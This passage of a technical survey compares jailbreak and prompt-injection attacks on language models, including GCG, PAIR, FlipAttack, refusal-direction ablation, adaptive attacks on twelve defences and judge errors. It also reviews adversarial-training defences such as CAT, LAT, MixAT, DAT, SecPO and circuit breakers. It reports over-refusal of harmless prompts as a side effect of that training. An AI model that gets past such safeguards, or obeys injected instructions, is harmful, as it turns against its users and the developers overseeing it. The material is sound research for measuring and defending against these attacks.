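| Granite-4.1-8B | 5.5% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 40.0% | 73.5% | – | – |

GCG is slow, so its rates for Qwen and Granite come from only 100 and 50 requests.

On Llama-2-7B, GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded about five times as often as PAIR or FlipAttack. On Llama-3-8B, there was no detectable difference between GCG and FlipAttack, whose 95% confidence intervals overlap (12.9% to 23.4% for GCG and 17.7% to 29.3% for FlipAttack). FlipAttack had the highest success rate of the four text attacks on four of the six models, leading by 1 to 15 percentage points. These results show no consistent advantage for white-box prompt search over a good black-box attack.

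Relying on one attack is risky. AutoDAN, which needs output probabilities but no gradients, succeeded on 89.5% of requests against Gemma-2-2B and none against Llama-3-8B, so testing Llama-3-8B with AutoDAN alone would have made it look completely safe.

On Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded at four times the rate of the best text attack in the table. It was only somewhat ahead of GCG on Llama-2-7B, and it roughly matched AutoDAN on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, FlipAttack beat it by at least 22 points. This is consistent with the set argument, because Coalson and Hong tested ablation only on unmodified requests. An attacker who can ablate Gemma's activations could instead send the FlipAttack prompts to the unmodified model and reach at least 82%. The gap between 60% and 44% for the two directions on the same model also suggests that a low rate can result from a poorly chosen direction rather than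 a robust model.

Other changes to the weights also produce high attack success rates. Coalson and Hong switched off small groups of neurons that respond to harmful requests but matter little for harmless ones. The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time on three of the four undefended models they tested, and those three lost less than 8% in accuracy on general questions. They counted successes by checking how the answers began, which is a looser standard than having a judge read the whole answer. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning also does better than text attacks on refusal-trained models.

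However, the table does not include the strongest text attacks available. Coalson and Hong also ran Best-of-N, which randomly changes spelling and capitalisation, on two of the models. It succeeded on 91.4% of requests to Llama-2-7B within 1,200 tries and 98% within 3,600. On Gemma-2-2B it reached 82%. The final rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 requests, but sampling error could not explain the Llama-2-7B result. PAIR's 11% had made that model look fairly resistant to black-box attacks. An attacker with a larger query budget could do better than both GCG and ablation without access to the model's internals.

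All four text attacks in the table worked on at least 40% of requests to Granite-4.1-8B, the most recent model in the comparison. All six models are small, with at most 14 billion weights, and none was trained to reason before answering. The clearest contrast so far for a large current model comes from a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nearly all requests without prefill but complied with nearly all of them when prefill was most effective. Prefill was less effective on Coalson and Hong's five older models, with an average success rate of 49.6% across different lengths of opening.

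### Attacks adapted to the defence

The share of requests that a search misses depends heavily on whether the attack is tailored to the target. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had used fixed lists of old attack prompts or general-purpose algorithms not adjusted to the defence.

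"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences with four kinds of adaptive attack, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. In all four, the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts, and uses them to improve the next proposal. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model received a description of the defence and had 32 sessions of five attempts each per target. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per target. The human testers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

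| Approach | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
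| Filter models | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Only RPO and circuit breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The results are strong evidence that static tests overstate security, but they include only two measurements of how well models with defences refuse harmful requests.

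Static tests can also fail to distinguish between defences. A standard injection template had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence and with each of the seven defences tested. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on text as "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on the text directly. But they tried a gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, where it came within two points of reinforcement learning. Their judgement is based more on experience with these methods than on a direct comparison, although the mixed results for GCG on undefended models support it.

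Humans and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. At least one human succeeded in every scenario, and the participants as a group needed fewer queries. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search therefore performed about as well as a strong individual but worse than the group.

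### Unequal effort

Comparing attacks by the number of attempts can be misleading, because one attempt may take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. Running a model with N weights over L tokens takes about

2 × N × L

operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. In their version of GCG, each round tests 128 candidate suffixes and computes one gradient, which together cost about as much as 131 forward passes. If the request and suffix come to 100 tokens, that is 131 × 100 = 13,100 tokens' worth of computation, or about 52 times the cost of generating a single 250-token answer.

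One study compared GCG with PAIR and with a set of ready-made jailbreak templates on 200 HarmBench requests. Each attack had ten steps. The study also measured the average computation per request that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, given here in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | GCG cost | PAIR cost | Template cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
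| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu3-8B, fully trained | 54% | 79% | 90% | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | Never reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Both black-box attacks did better than GCG on every model and used much less computation. But GCG ran for only ten rounds of 128 candidates, or 1,280 tests per request, which is 0.5% of the 256,000 in its original settings. The table shows that GCG is a poor choice for an attacker with little computing power, and leaves open what it could achieve with a normal amount. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't adapt any of the attacks to the models.

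Measuring the effort an attack takes reveals differences that success rates hide. Between the 0.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, the effort needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG, the more demanding attack, but only 2.8-fold for the templates, which still took little effort. The templates' success rate barely changed, from 99% to 94%.

The choice of attack can even determine whether a training method appears to help or hurt. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with added reinforcement learning for safety. This training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on adversarial prompts in natural language and so learned little about strings of odd tokens. That could explain why it gained no protection against GCG, but not why it became more vulnerable.

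GCG's fixed target may be part of the reason. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that nearly all such targets begin with "Sure, here". A model whose compliant answers normally start differently is harder to push towards that opening, so it looks safer than it is. If the extra training changed how Qwen3-4B begins its answers, GCG's success rate could change even if the model's tendency to comply did not. Neither paper tests this explanation on the Qwen models.

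### Details of the implementation

The same attack on the same model can give very different results, even when researchers are careful. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat template (the fixed text that software wraps around each message before passing it to the model), token filter and numerical precision.

| Setup | GCG success |
|---|---|
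| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Template recommended by Meta | 77% |
| Meta's template, non-English characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Meta's template, weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The 38-point range is larger than many of the differences that papers report between attacks. Even omitting a space token from the start of the target lowered the success rate by 28% in their test. Llama-2's strongest tendency is to start its answer with that token, and without it the optimiser has to work against that tendency.

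Some errors make the attack look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used implementations of GCG often fail to exclude special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a user's turn, and other sequences that no user could type. A search that uses them includes prompts that a black-box attacker can't submit. Its success may then come from this extra write access rather than from the gradient, and the comparison is meant to distinguish between the two.

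### Random changes to text and to embeddings

Most comparisons between text and embedding attacks change both the attacker's access and the search method. *Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, includes one that keeps the method almost the same. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it compares Best-of-N-style random edits to the text of 100 requests with random noise added to the embeddings of the same requests. For the median request, a single try succeeded 1.2% of the time with text edits, 4.4% with embedding noise at one strength, and 0.5% with weaker noise.

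Write access to the embeddings was therefore no advantage in itself. The noise did better than the text edits at some strengths and worse at others, and increasing its strength further didn't help because the answers began to lose coherence. The set argument doesn't settle this case, since the noise stays close to fixed requests and can't reach a real rewording.

The direction of the noise mattered much more than its size. In another experiment on the same model, the paper uses a gradient to shift the noise towards values that a probe on the activations associates with harmful answers, without changing the total amount of noise. The success rate per try rose from 5.6% to 38.1%. With an equally large shift in a random direction, it was 5.8%. The experiment covered only 30 requests with four noise patterns each, but the large difference suggests that embedding attacks are powerful because they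 combine write access with gradients.

The size of the effect depends on which classifier scores the answers. These figures come from Granite Guardian, a small model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. When HarmBench's classifier scored the same experiment, the success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

### Judges

*Escaping Alignment* includes a blind manual check of 500 answers to see which judge was more accurate. Only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 answers that only Granite flagged were harmful, so nearly all the apparent attack successes it counted there were false.

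HarmBench's classifier had the opposite weakness. It found 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught, while Granite found 85%. The check also found 3 harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed as safe. The two judges passed about 3.8 million of the experiment's 4 million answers, so at the same rate both would have missed around 119,000 harmful answers, compared with roughly 29,000 harmful ones among the answers that at least one judge flagged. The estimate is rough because it rests on 3 answers and the check counted even partial or degraded help as harmful.

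A judge's mistakes matter more because they affect some attacks more than others. Beyer and colleagues had HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge score more than 5 million answers. Success rates under the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The models with such large differences included four variants of Mistral 7B. An attack or a defence often changes the style of a model's answers, and a judge may never have seen that style in training.

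An automated attacker can also learn to exploit its own scoring. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score in a test of StruQ by repeating a string many times. Models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence that the defence had failed. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases, which is practical for a few hundred successes but not for millions of answers.

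### Small samples and many chances

Most jailbreak collections contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, which gives a measured rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The interval assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but real users write in more varied ways.

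Samples of this size are good enough to detect large effects, such as the difference between 23% and 92% on Llama-3-8B, which is far too big to be chance. But the difference between GCG's 17.5% and FlipAttack's 23% could be chance, and a ranking of text attacks based on such small gaps could easily change with another 200 requests.

Scoring rules can create larger differences. Many tests count a request as broken if any of several attempts works. This is reasonable for estimating V, because a real attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. But every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 20 attempts, as in the embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues, produce at least one false success 18% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1% and 7,200 attempts, the figure is over 99.9%. Best-of-N's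 98% success rate on Llama-2-7B needs checking for this reason. The same procedure gave 14% on a copy of the model with Coalson and Hong's defence, so errors on plain refusals can't explain the result, but errors on garbled answers might explain some of it.

Averaging over attempts has the opposite effect. In the human competition, 0.3% of the entries against one version of GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching succeeded, yet the participants eventually beat every challenge. Coalson and Hong report success rates on Llama-3-8B of 3.1% for a collection of jailbreaks written by internet users and 3.2% for an attack that tries different forms of persuasion. Judging by the width of their confidence intervals, they tested about 10 versions of each request for the first and 40 for the second. These rates are therefore per attempt, and someone who tried every version would probably do better.

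The gap on Llama-3-8B also depends on this choice. Coalson and Hong give a separate rate for each attack, but not the share of requests that fell to at least one. An attacker using GCG, PAIR and FlipAttack together would reach 23% if their successes overlapped as much as possible, and 59% (17.5 + 18.5 + 23) if they didn't overlap at all. Ablation's lead over the three text attacks combined is therefore between 34 and 70 percentage points.

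## Training on worst-case internal perturbations

Developers can train a model against the same internal changes that attackers make. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model at every training step, and the developer updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Attacks on embeddings and activations are fast enough to run thousands of times during training, and models trained on them also resist many text attacks. These models remain weak against requests worded very differently from the training examples, and in most tests they refuse many more harmless requests.

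### One training step

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard objective for adversarial training:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with δ no longer than ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss, and E for the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit ε, and the outer minimisation finds weights that give the correct answer despite it.

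Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), applies this objective to refusal. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. CAT adds a vector to the embedding of every token in the request and, with the model's weights fixed, adjusts these vectors by gradient steps to make ŷ more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten gradient steps and capped each vector's length at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

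The program then holds the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to reduce

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary requests x_u with helpful answers y_u, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by refusing everything. The next training step starts with a new attack on the updated model.

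An invented example shows what the weights have to prevent. Suppose an embedding e has two numbers, and the log-odds of answering rather than refusing are z = w · e + b, with w = (30, 40). A harmful request has z = −2, so the model answers it 12% of the time. The most damaging perturbation of length 0.1 points along w, so it is (0.06, 0.08). It raises z by 30 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.08 = 5, to 3, and the model then answers 95% of the time.

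Lowering b by 3 would bring the attacked request down to even odds. It would also lower a harmless request from z = 2 to z = −1, so the model would answer it 27% of the time instead of 88%. Shrinking w would weaken the perturbation's effect, but the model also uses w to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adversarial training therefore tends to cause over-refusal unless the model learns a better way to separate them.

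### Why perturbing embeddings is cheaper

An earlier method, R2D2, trained models on text suffixes from GCG, which has to test hundreds of candidates per round. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, each attack in R2D2 took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model, compared with 10 of each in CAT. They estimate that R2D2 required at least 299 times as much computation as CAT over a whole training run.

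CAT, which takes less compute than R2D2, also protected against text attacks. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 and 10% after CAT. PAIR still worked well against two of the other models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. In a separate test on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues removed the perturbations from a variant of the method and found that it gave no protection, so the extra fine-tuning alone can't explain the improvement. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but the p-value they report implies only about four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

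The training requests were mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the models partly learned to refuse that grammatical form. In an early sign of this problem, the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when a user asked in that style, yet it explained how to build a bomb when the user asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this and saw the same tendency in their own models.

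### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the activations. Later layers are thought to represent more abstract features, so a perturbation there may imitate many different prompts at once. In early, untargeted versions, the attacker only tried to make the desired answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) instead made the attacker aim for a specific harmful answer. The attack perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and changed only the activations of the request's tokens.

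On Llama-3-8B, they combined this with embedding perturbations and compared the result with ordinary refusal training. GCG's success rate was 19.7% on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after the combined method. For prefilled answers, the rates were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the additional refusal training, which needed a ninth of the computation. PAIR was an exception. Refusal training alone raised its success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%.

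Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the refusal direction while the model trains to refuse, instead of searching for a perturbation (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*). Without its main signal of harm, the model has to learn to rely on others. Training changes the activations, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

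Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by showing that the refusal direction does more damage than most of 99 random directions, at least when taken from the last few layers. This is a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect. A comparison with perturbations found using gradients would have been more informative. Their results on Llama-3-8B are better evidence. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

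| Training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

The ablation column matters most for open-weight models, because it measures an attack on the model's internals. CAT and LAT cut GCG's success by more than half, but ablation still worked on 36.5% of requests with CAT and 45% with LAT. Even training on perturbed activations gave little protection against a different change to the activations. ReFAT did much better, lowering ablation's success on Gemma-7B from 92.8% to 18.8%, but its training used nearly the same attack as the test. Yu and colleagues didn't try ablating several directions, or a direction learned by gradient descent.

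ReFAT also failed against some GCG suffixes that got the model to answer in Italian or slang, both of which were rare in the prompts used to compute the refusal direction.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which also ablates the refusal direction during training but computes that direction only once, beforehand. Directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to cause refusal when added or to stop it when ablated. A fixed direction avoids that problem, but as the weights change, the model may come to rely on a different direction, which an attacker could compute from the trained model.

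### Adding text attacks

A perturbation of a plain request stays tied to that request's wording. *MixAT* (2025) therefore starts half of its perturbations from paraphrases. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the program then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. Formally, the training attacks have the form

x′ + δ, where x′ is a paraphrase of x and δ is no longer than ε

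Paraphrases are cheap to generate, so a training run for Llama-3-8B cost about $8. Adding a small share of GCG suffixes raised the cost to $64.

The paper reports the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. On Llama-3-8B, this share was 90% for the original model, 82.5% after CAT, 70% after training on paraphrases alone, and 25% after MixAT. A version of MixAT with GCG suffixes lowered it to 15%, a difference of only four of the 40 requests.

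Perturbing the paraphrases worked better than using paraphrases and perturbations separately, which left 37.5% of requests open to attack. Training also worked better when the attacks were generated against the model's current weights. Generating them all against the original weights raised the share of requests open to attack after MixAT training from 25% to 52.5%.

### Why protection might carry over to text

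*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account of why training on embeddings helps against attacks on the input. An embedding matrix turns a change in the input into a change in the embeddings. If the matrix at most doubles the length of a change, for example, any input change of length 1 becomes an embedding change of length 2 or less. A model that handles every embedding perturbation up to length 2 can therefore handle every such input change.

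Their proof concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention. The prompt contains N worked examples of a regression problem, and the model has to predict the answer to a new case. The attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each, much as a suffix attack changes the end of a prompt. The model's expected error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where ε is the size of the embedding perturbations in training. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. With the singular values held fixed, a larger ε lowers the first term.

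This result doesn't show that the error itself falls, because it is only an upper bound. The bound also has a constant term that remains however large ε is, and the singular values may change with ε. The simplified model takes continuous inputs, doesn't represent refusal, and allows only changes of limited size. The theory is therefore more relevant to a suffix added to a familiar request than to a completely new wording.

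The bound suggests that very large and very small singular values both make a model less robust, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to CAT's objective. They tested the new method, ER-CAT, on six models. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6% with ER-CAT, and answer quality stayed about the same. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the model's answers beat a reference model's 65% of the time, up from 37%. On Llama-3.1-8B, answer quality fell from 46% to 30%, with no consistent gain in safety.

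These results are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT. That change alone could have improved answer quality on Vicuna. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

### Requests outside the training data

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that earlier methods solved the wrong half of the problem. The objective that matters is the average worst-case loss over all the prompts people might write:

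R_pop = E over (x, y) from q of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where q is the distribution of natural text. Developers don't have q, so they average over a small dataset instead. A model can then fail because the training attack missed the worst perturbation of a known prompt, or because the dataset contained nothing like the prompt an attacker writes. Better perturbations only help with the first kind of failure.

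Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model to cover more prompts. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere, while most language models write from left to right. They gave it the compliant opening of a harmful answer and had it write the prompt that might have come before. The method needs no gradients from the target and produces much more varied prompts than GCG. Prompts found for Llama-3-8B also transferred to five other models better than those from GCG or Best-of-N, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to many models.

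Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, kept the 16 that got the most harmful answers from the target model, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. "Repeated request" means sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request, and "diffusion" means trying 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. A request counts towards "any attack" if at least one of the five attacks succeeded on it.

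| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Diffusion | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

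CAT and LAT stopped nearly all GCG, Best-of-N and repeated-request attacks, but the diffusion prompts still worked on about nine requests in ten. In MixAT's own evaluation, the overall attack success rate for its version with GCG was 15%. The rate for the same released model was 77% here, mainly because the test included a kind of prompt that its developers hadn't used.

Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of the perturbations in CAT or DAT and restricted them only through the number of gradient steps, so the cause isn't simply that the perturbations were too small. Such a perturbation can in principle turn a request into any other text with the same number of tokens, but the optimiser moves the embeddings in whatever direction makes the harmful answer most likely, and most points it reaches correspond to no real text. Learning to refuse at those points does little to prepare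 the model for a natural request with different words, length and structure.

Perturbations were still necessary. Training on the diffusion prompts alone taught the model to refuse new wordings and gave the lowest success rate for diffusion attacks, at 23%. But Best-of-N attacks, which randomly change spelling and capitalisation, still had an 88% success rate.

The number and quality of the prompts also mattered. As the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion attacks fell from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the rate was 61%, higher than with a single good prompt.

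Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss over the diffusion model's prompts differs from R_pop by at most 2Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η is the average distance between its prompts and those in natural text. They assume a value for η rather than measuring it, so the theorem explains why a better generator should help but gives no guarantee for a particular model.

DAT's advantage in the table depends almost entirely on the diffusion attack, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. Without that attack, the overall attack success rate would be between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT, depending on how much the other attacks' successes overlap. The training and test requests came from different collections, so memorisation alone doesn't explain DAT's result, but DAT was trained on this type of prompt and the other methods weren't.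 The five attacks don't include past-tense or translated requests, which are Hu and colleagues' main examples of the gap, or any attack designed specifically against DAT. The results show convincingly that CAT, LAT and MixAT have a large weakness, but it is much less certain whether DAT removes that weakness or has a different one.

The results on Qwen2.5-14B were similar. At least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT with GCG and 18% after DAT.

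### The cost in over-refusal

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 66% of them, and the versions trained with CAT or DAT complied with 46%. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 75% to 54% with CAT and 46% with DAT. Gentler training leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but it also gives less protection. When DAT kept compliance close to the original level, it was only about as robust as earlier methods, and most diffusion prompts succeed against those methods.

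Other researchers measured very different rates for the same model and, in the case of LAT, apparently for the same released weights.

| Llama-3-8B version | Yu and colleagues | *MixAT* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 98.0% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 96.6% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 98.0% | 63.6% | 44.4% |
| The paper's own method | 97.6% (ReFAT) | 40.0% (MixAT) | 46.4% (DAT) |

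Yu and colleagues found that these three methods barely reduced compliance on Llama-3-8B, although on Mistral-7B it fell from 92.4% to 83.6% with CAT and to 88.4% with ReFAT. Their training data for ReFAT included 150 XSTest examples, which could explain ReFAT's high score on Llama-3-8B but not LAT's, since they downloaded the LAT model already trained. The scoring is a more likely explanation, because they measured compliance with three classifiers built to detect harmful content, which may not be good at detecting refusals. The other two papers disagree about the original model but agree that adversarial training greatly reduces compliance, and their evidence is more convincing.

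Standard benchmarks mostly miss this side effect. DAT left Llama-3-8B's MMLU score unchanged at 64%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run such benchmarks without the chat template, which normal use always includes, so a model that refuses most requests in conversation can still score well. Conversational tests show a larger loss. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate against a reference model from 91% to 16%.

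### A contrary result from prompt injection

A model facing prompt injection has to ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task, so it can't just refuse everything. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether embedding perturbations help. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injected instruction, optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model obey it, and trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to ignore the instruction. They tried three positions for the vectors.

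None of the six versions did better than training on fixed text templates. Injections succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases after training on embeddings and in 1.8% after training on text. Ten optimisation steps gave more protection than five but did more damage. With the vectors placed between sentences, for example, the score on MMLU-Pro fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

The test left little room for improvement, because it used fixed injections that the text-trained model already resisted. The comparison doesn't include adaptive attacks, against which that model failed badly and training on embeddings had more room to help. It also covers only one model and one training loss. The result is a reason not to assume that CAT's benefits extend to other problems, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that CAT helps against GCG.

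Chen and colleagues had more success with text attacks found during training. For each example, a version of PAIR tried 240 injections against the current model and kept the best. They also changed the loss. Ordinary DPO keeps the trained model close to a reference copy, but the reference copy obeys injections, so this holds back the training. Their SecPO loss gives the reference copy the same input without the injection:

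−log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x_inj)/π_ref(y_c|x_clean) − log π(y_r|x_inj)/π_ref(y_r|x_clean) ] )

Here y_c is the answer to the user's task, y_r is the answer to the injected instruction, x_inj is the input with the injection and x_clean is the input without it. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for three adaptive attacks that Chen and colleagues didn't use in training.

| Training | Evolutionary search | Tree search (TAP) | Reinforcement learning |
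|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Text search, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Text search, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The defended model averaged 47.5% on six tests of ability, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model, so this protection caused no visible loss of ability.

Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, which is far more compute than CAT needs but an amount many companies can afford. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without searching again, and the success rate of an adaptive attack on the model's use of software tools fell from 78.8% to 8.8%. Researchers originally perturbed embeddings because text attacks required so much compute, which is now less of an obstacle.

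Similar training might work for refusal. The reference copy would receive the plain harmful request, which it usually refuses, and the model in training would receive a disguised version. Chen and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from their study. Over-refusal could be a bigger problem with jailbreaks, because a model that learns to refuse disguised requests may also refuse harmless ones that look similar.

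## Rebuilding refusal: circuit breakers and redundant directions

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep refusing under attack, while two other defences change how the model processes a harmful request. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that would lead to a harmful answer, so the model struggles to write one even after an attack has stopped it from refusing. Redundancy training gives the model several separate ways to refuse, so an attacker who disables one still faces the others. Circuit breakers did well in their original tests in 2024, but stronger attacks later defeated them, some using text and others manipulating the model's internals. Redundancy training is newer, and its developers haven't yet tested it against most of the attacks that defeated circuit breakers.

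### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary refusal training trains only what the model writes. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still compute everything it needs for the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt that computation. They reasoned that many different prompts might lead a model to write bomb-making instructions, but that the model has to represent the instructions internally each time. Developers who targeted those representations would need examples of harmful answers but not of attacks.

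Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other learns a low-rank correction to its weights, as in LoRA. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations, h_ref and h_new, at chosen layers. On harmful text, it minimises the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_ref, h_new))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. On harmless text, it minimises the retain loss

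L_retain = ‖h_ref − h_new‖

which is the distance between them.

Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4) and the trained copy's is (4, 3). The cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two copies represent the sentence nearly the same way. Training turns the new activation away from the old one until they are at right angles, for example at (−4, 3), where the loss is zero. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss. On a harmless sentence, moving from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) would give a loss of 0.5, although the direction hasn't changed.

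At step t of T, the full loss is

α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where α sets the overall strength. Training therefore begins almost entirely with rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses.

The training text matters because the method can only reroute activations that occur during training. Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, so including them in the text could trigger its refusal mechanism instead of the process that produces harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the answers. The harmless text consisted of ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. For Llama-3, they also added some examples of refusals to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

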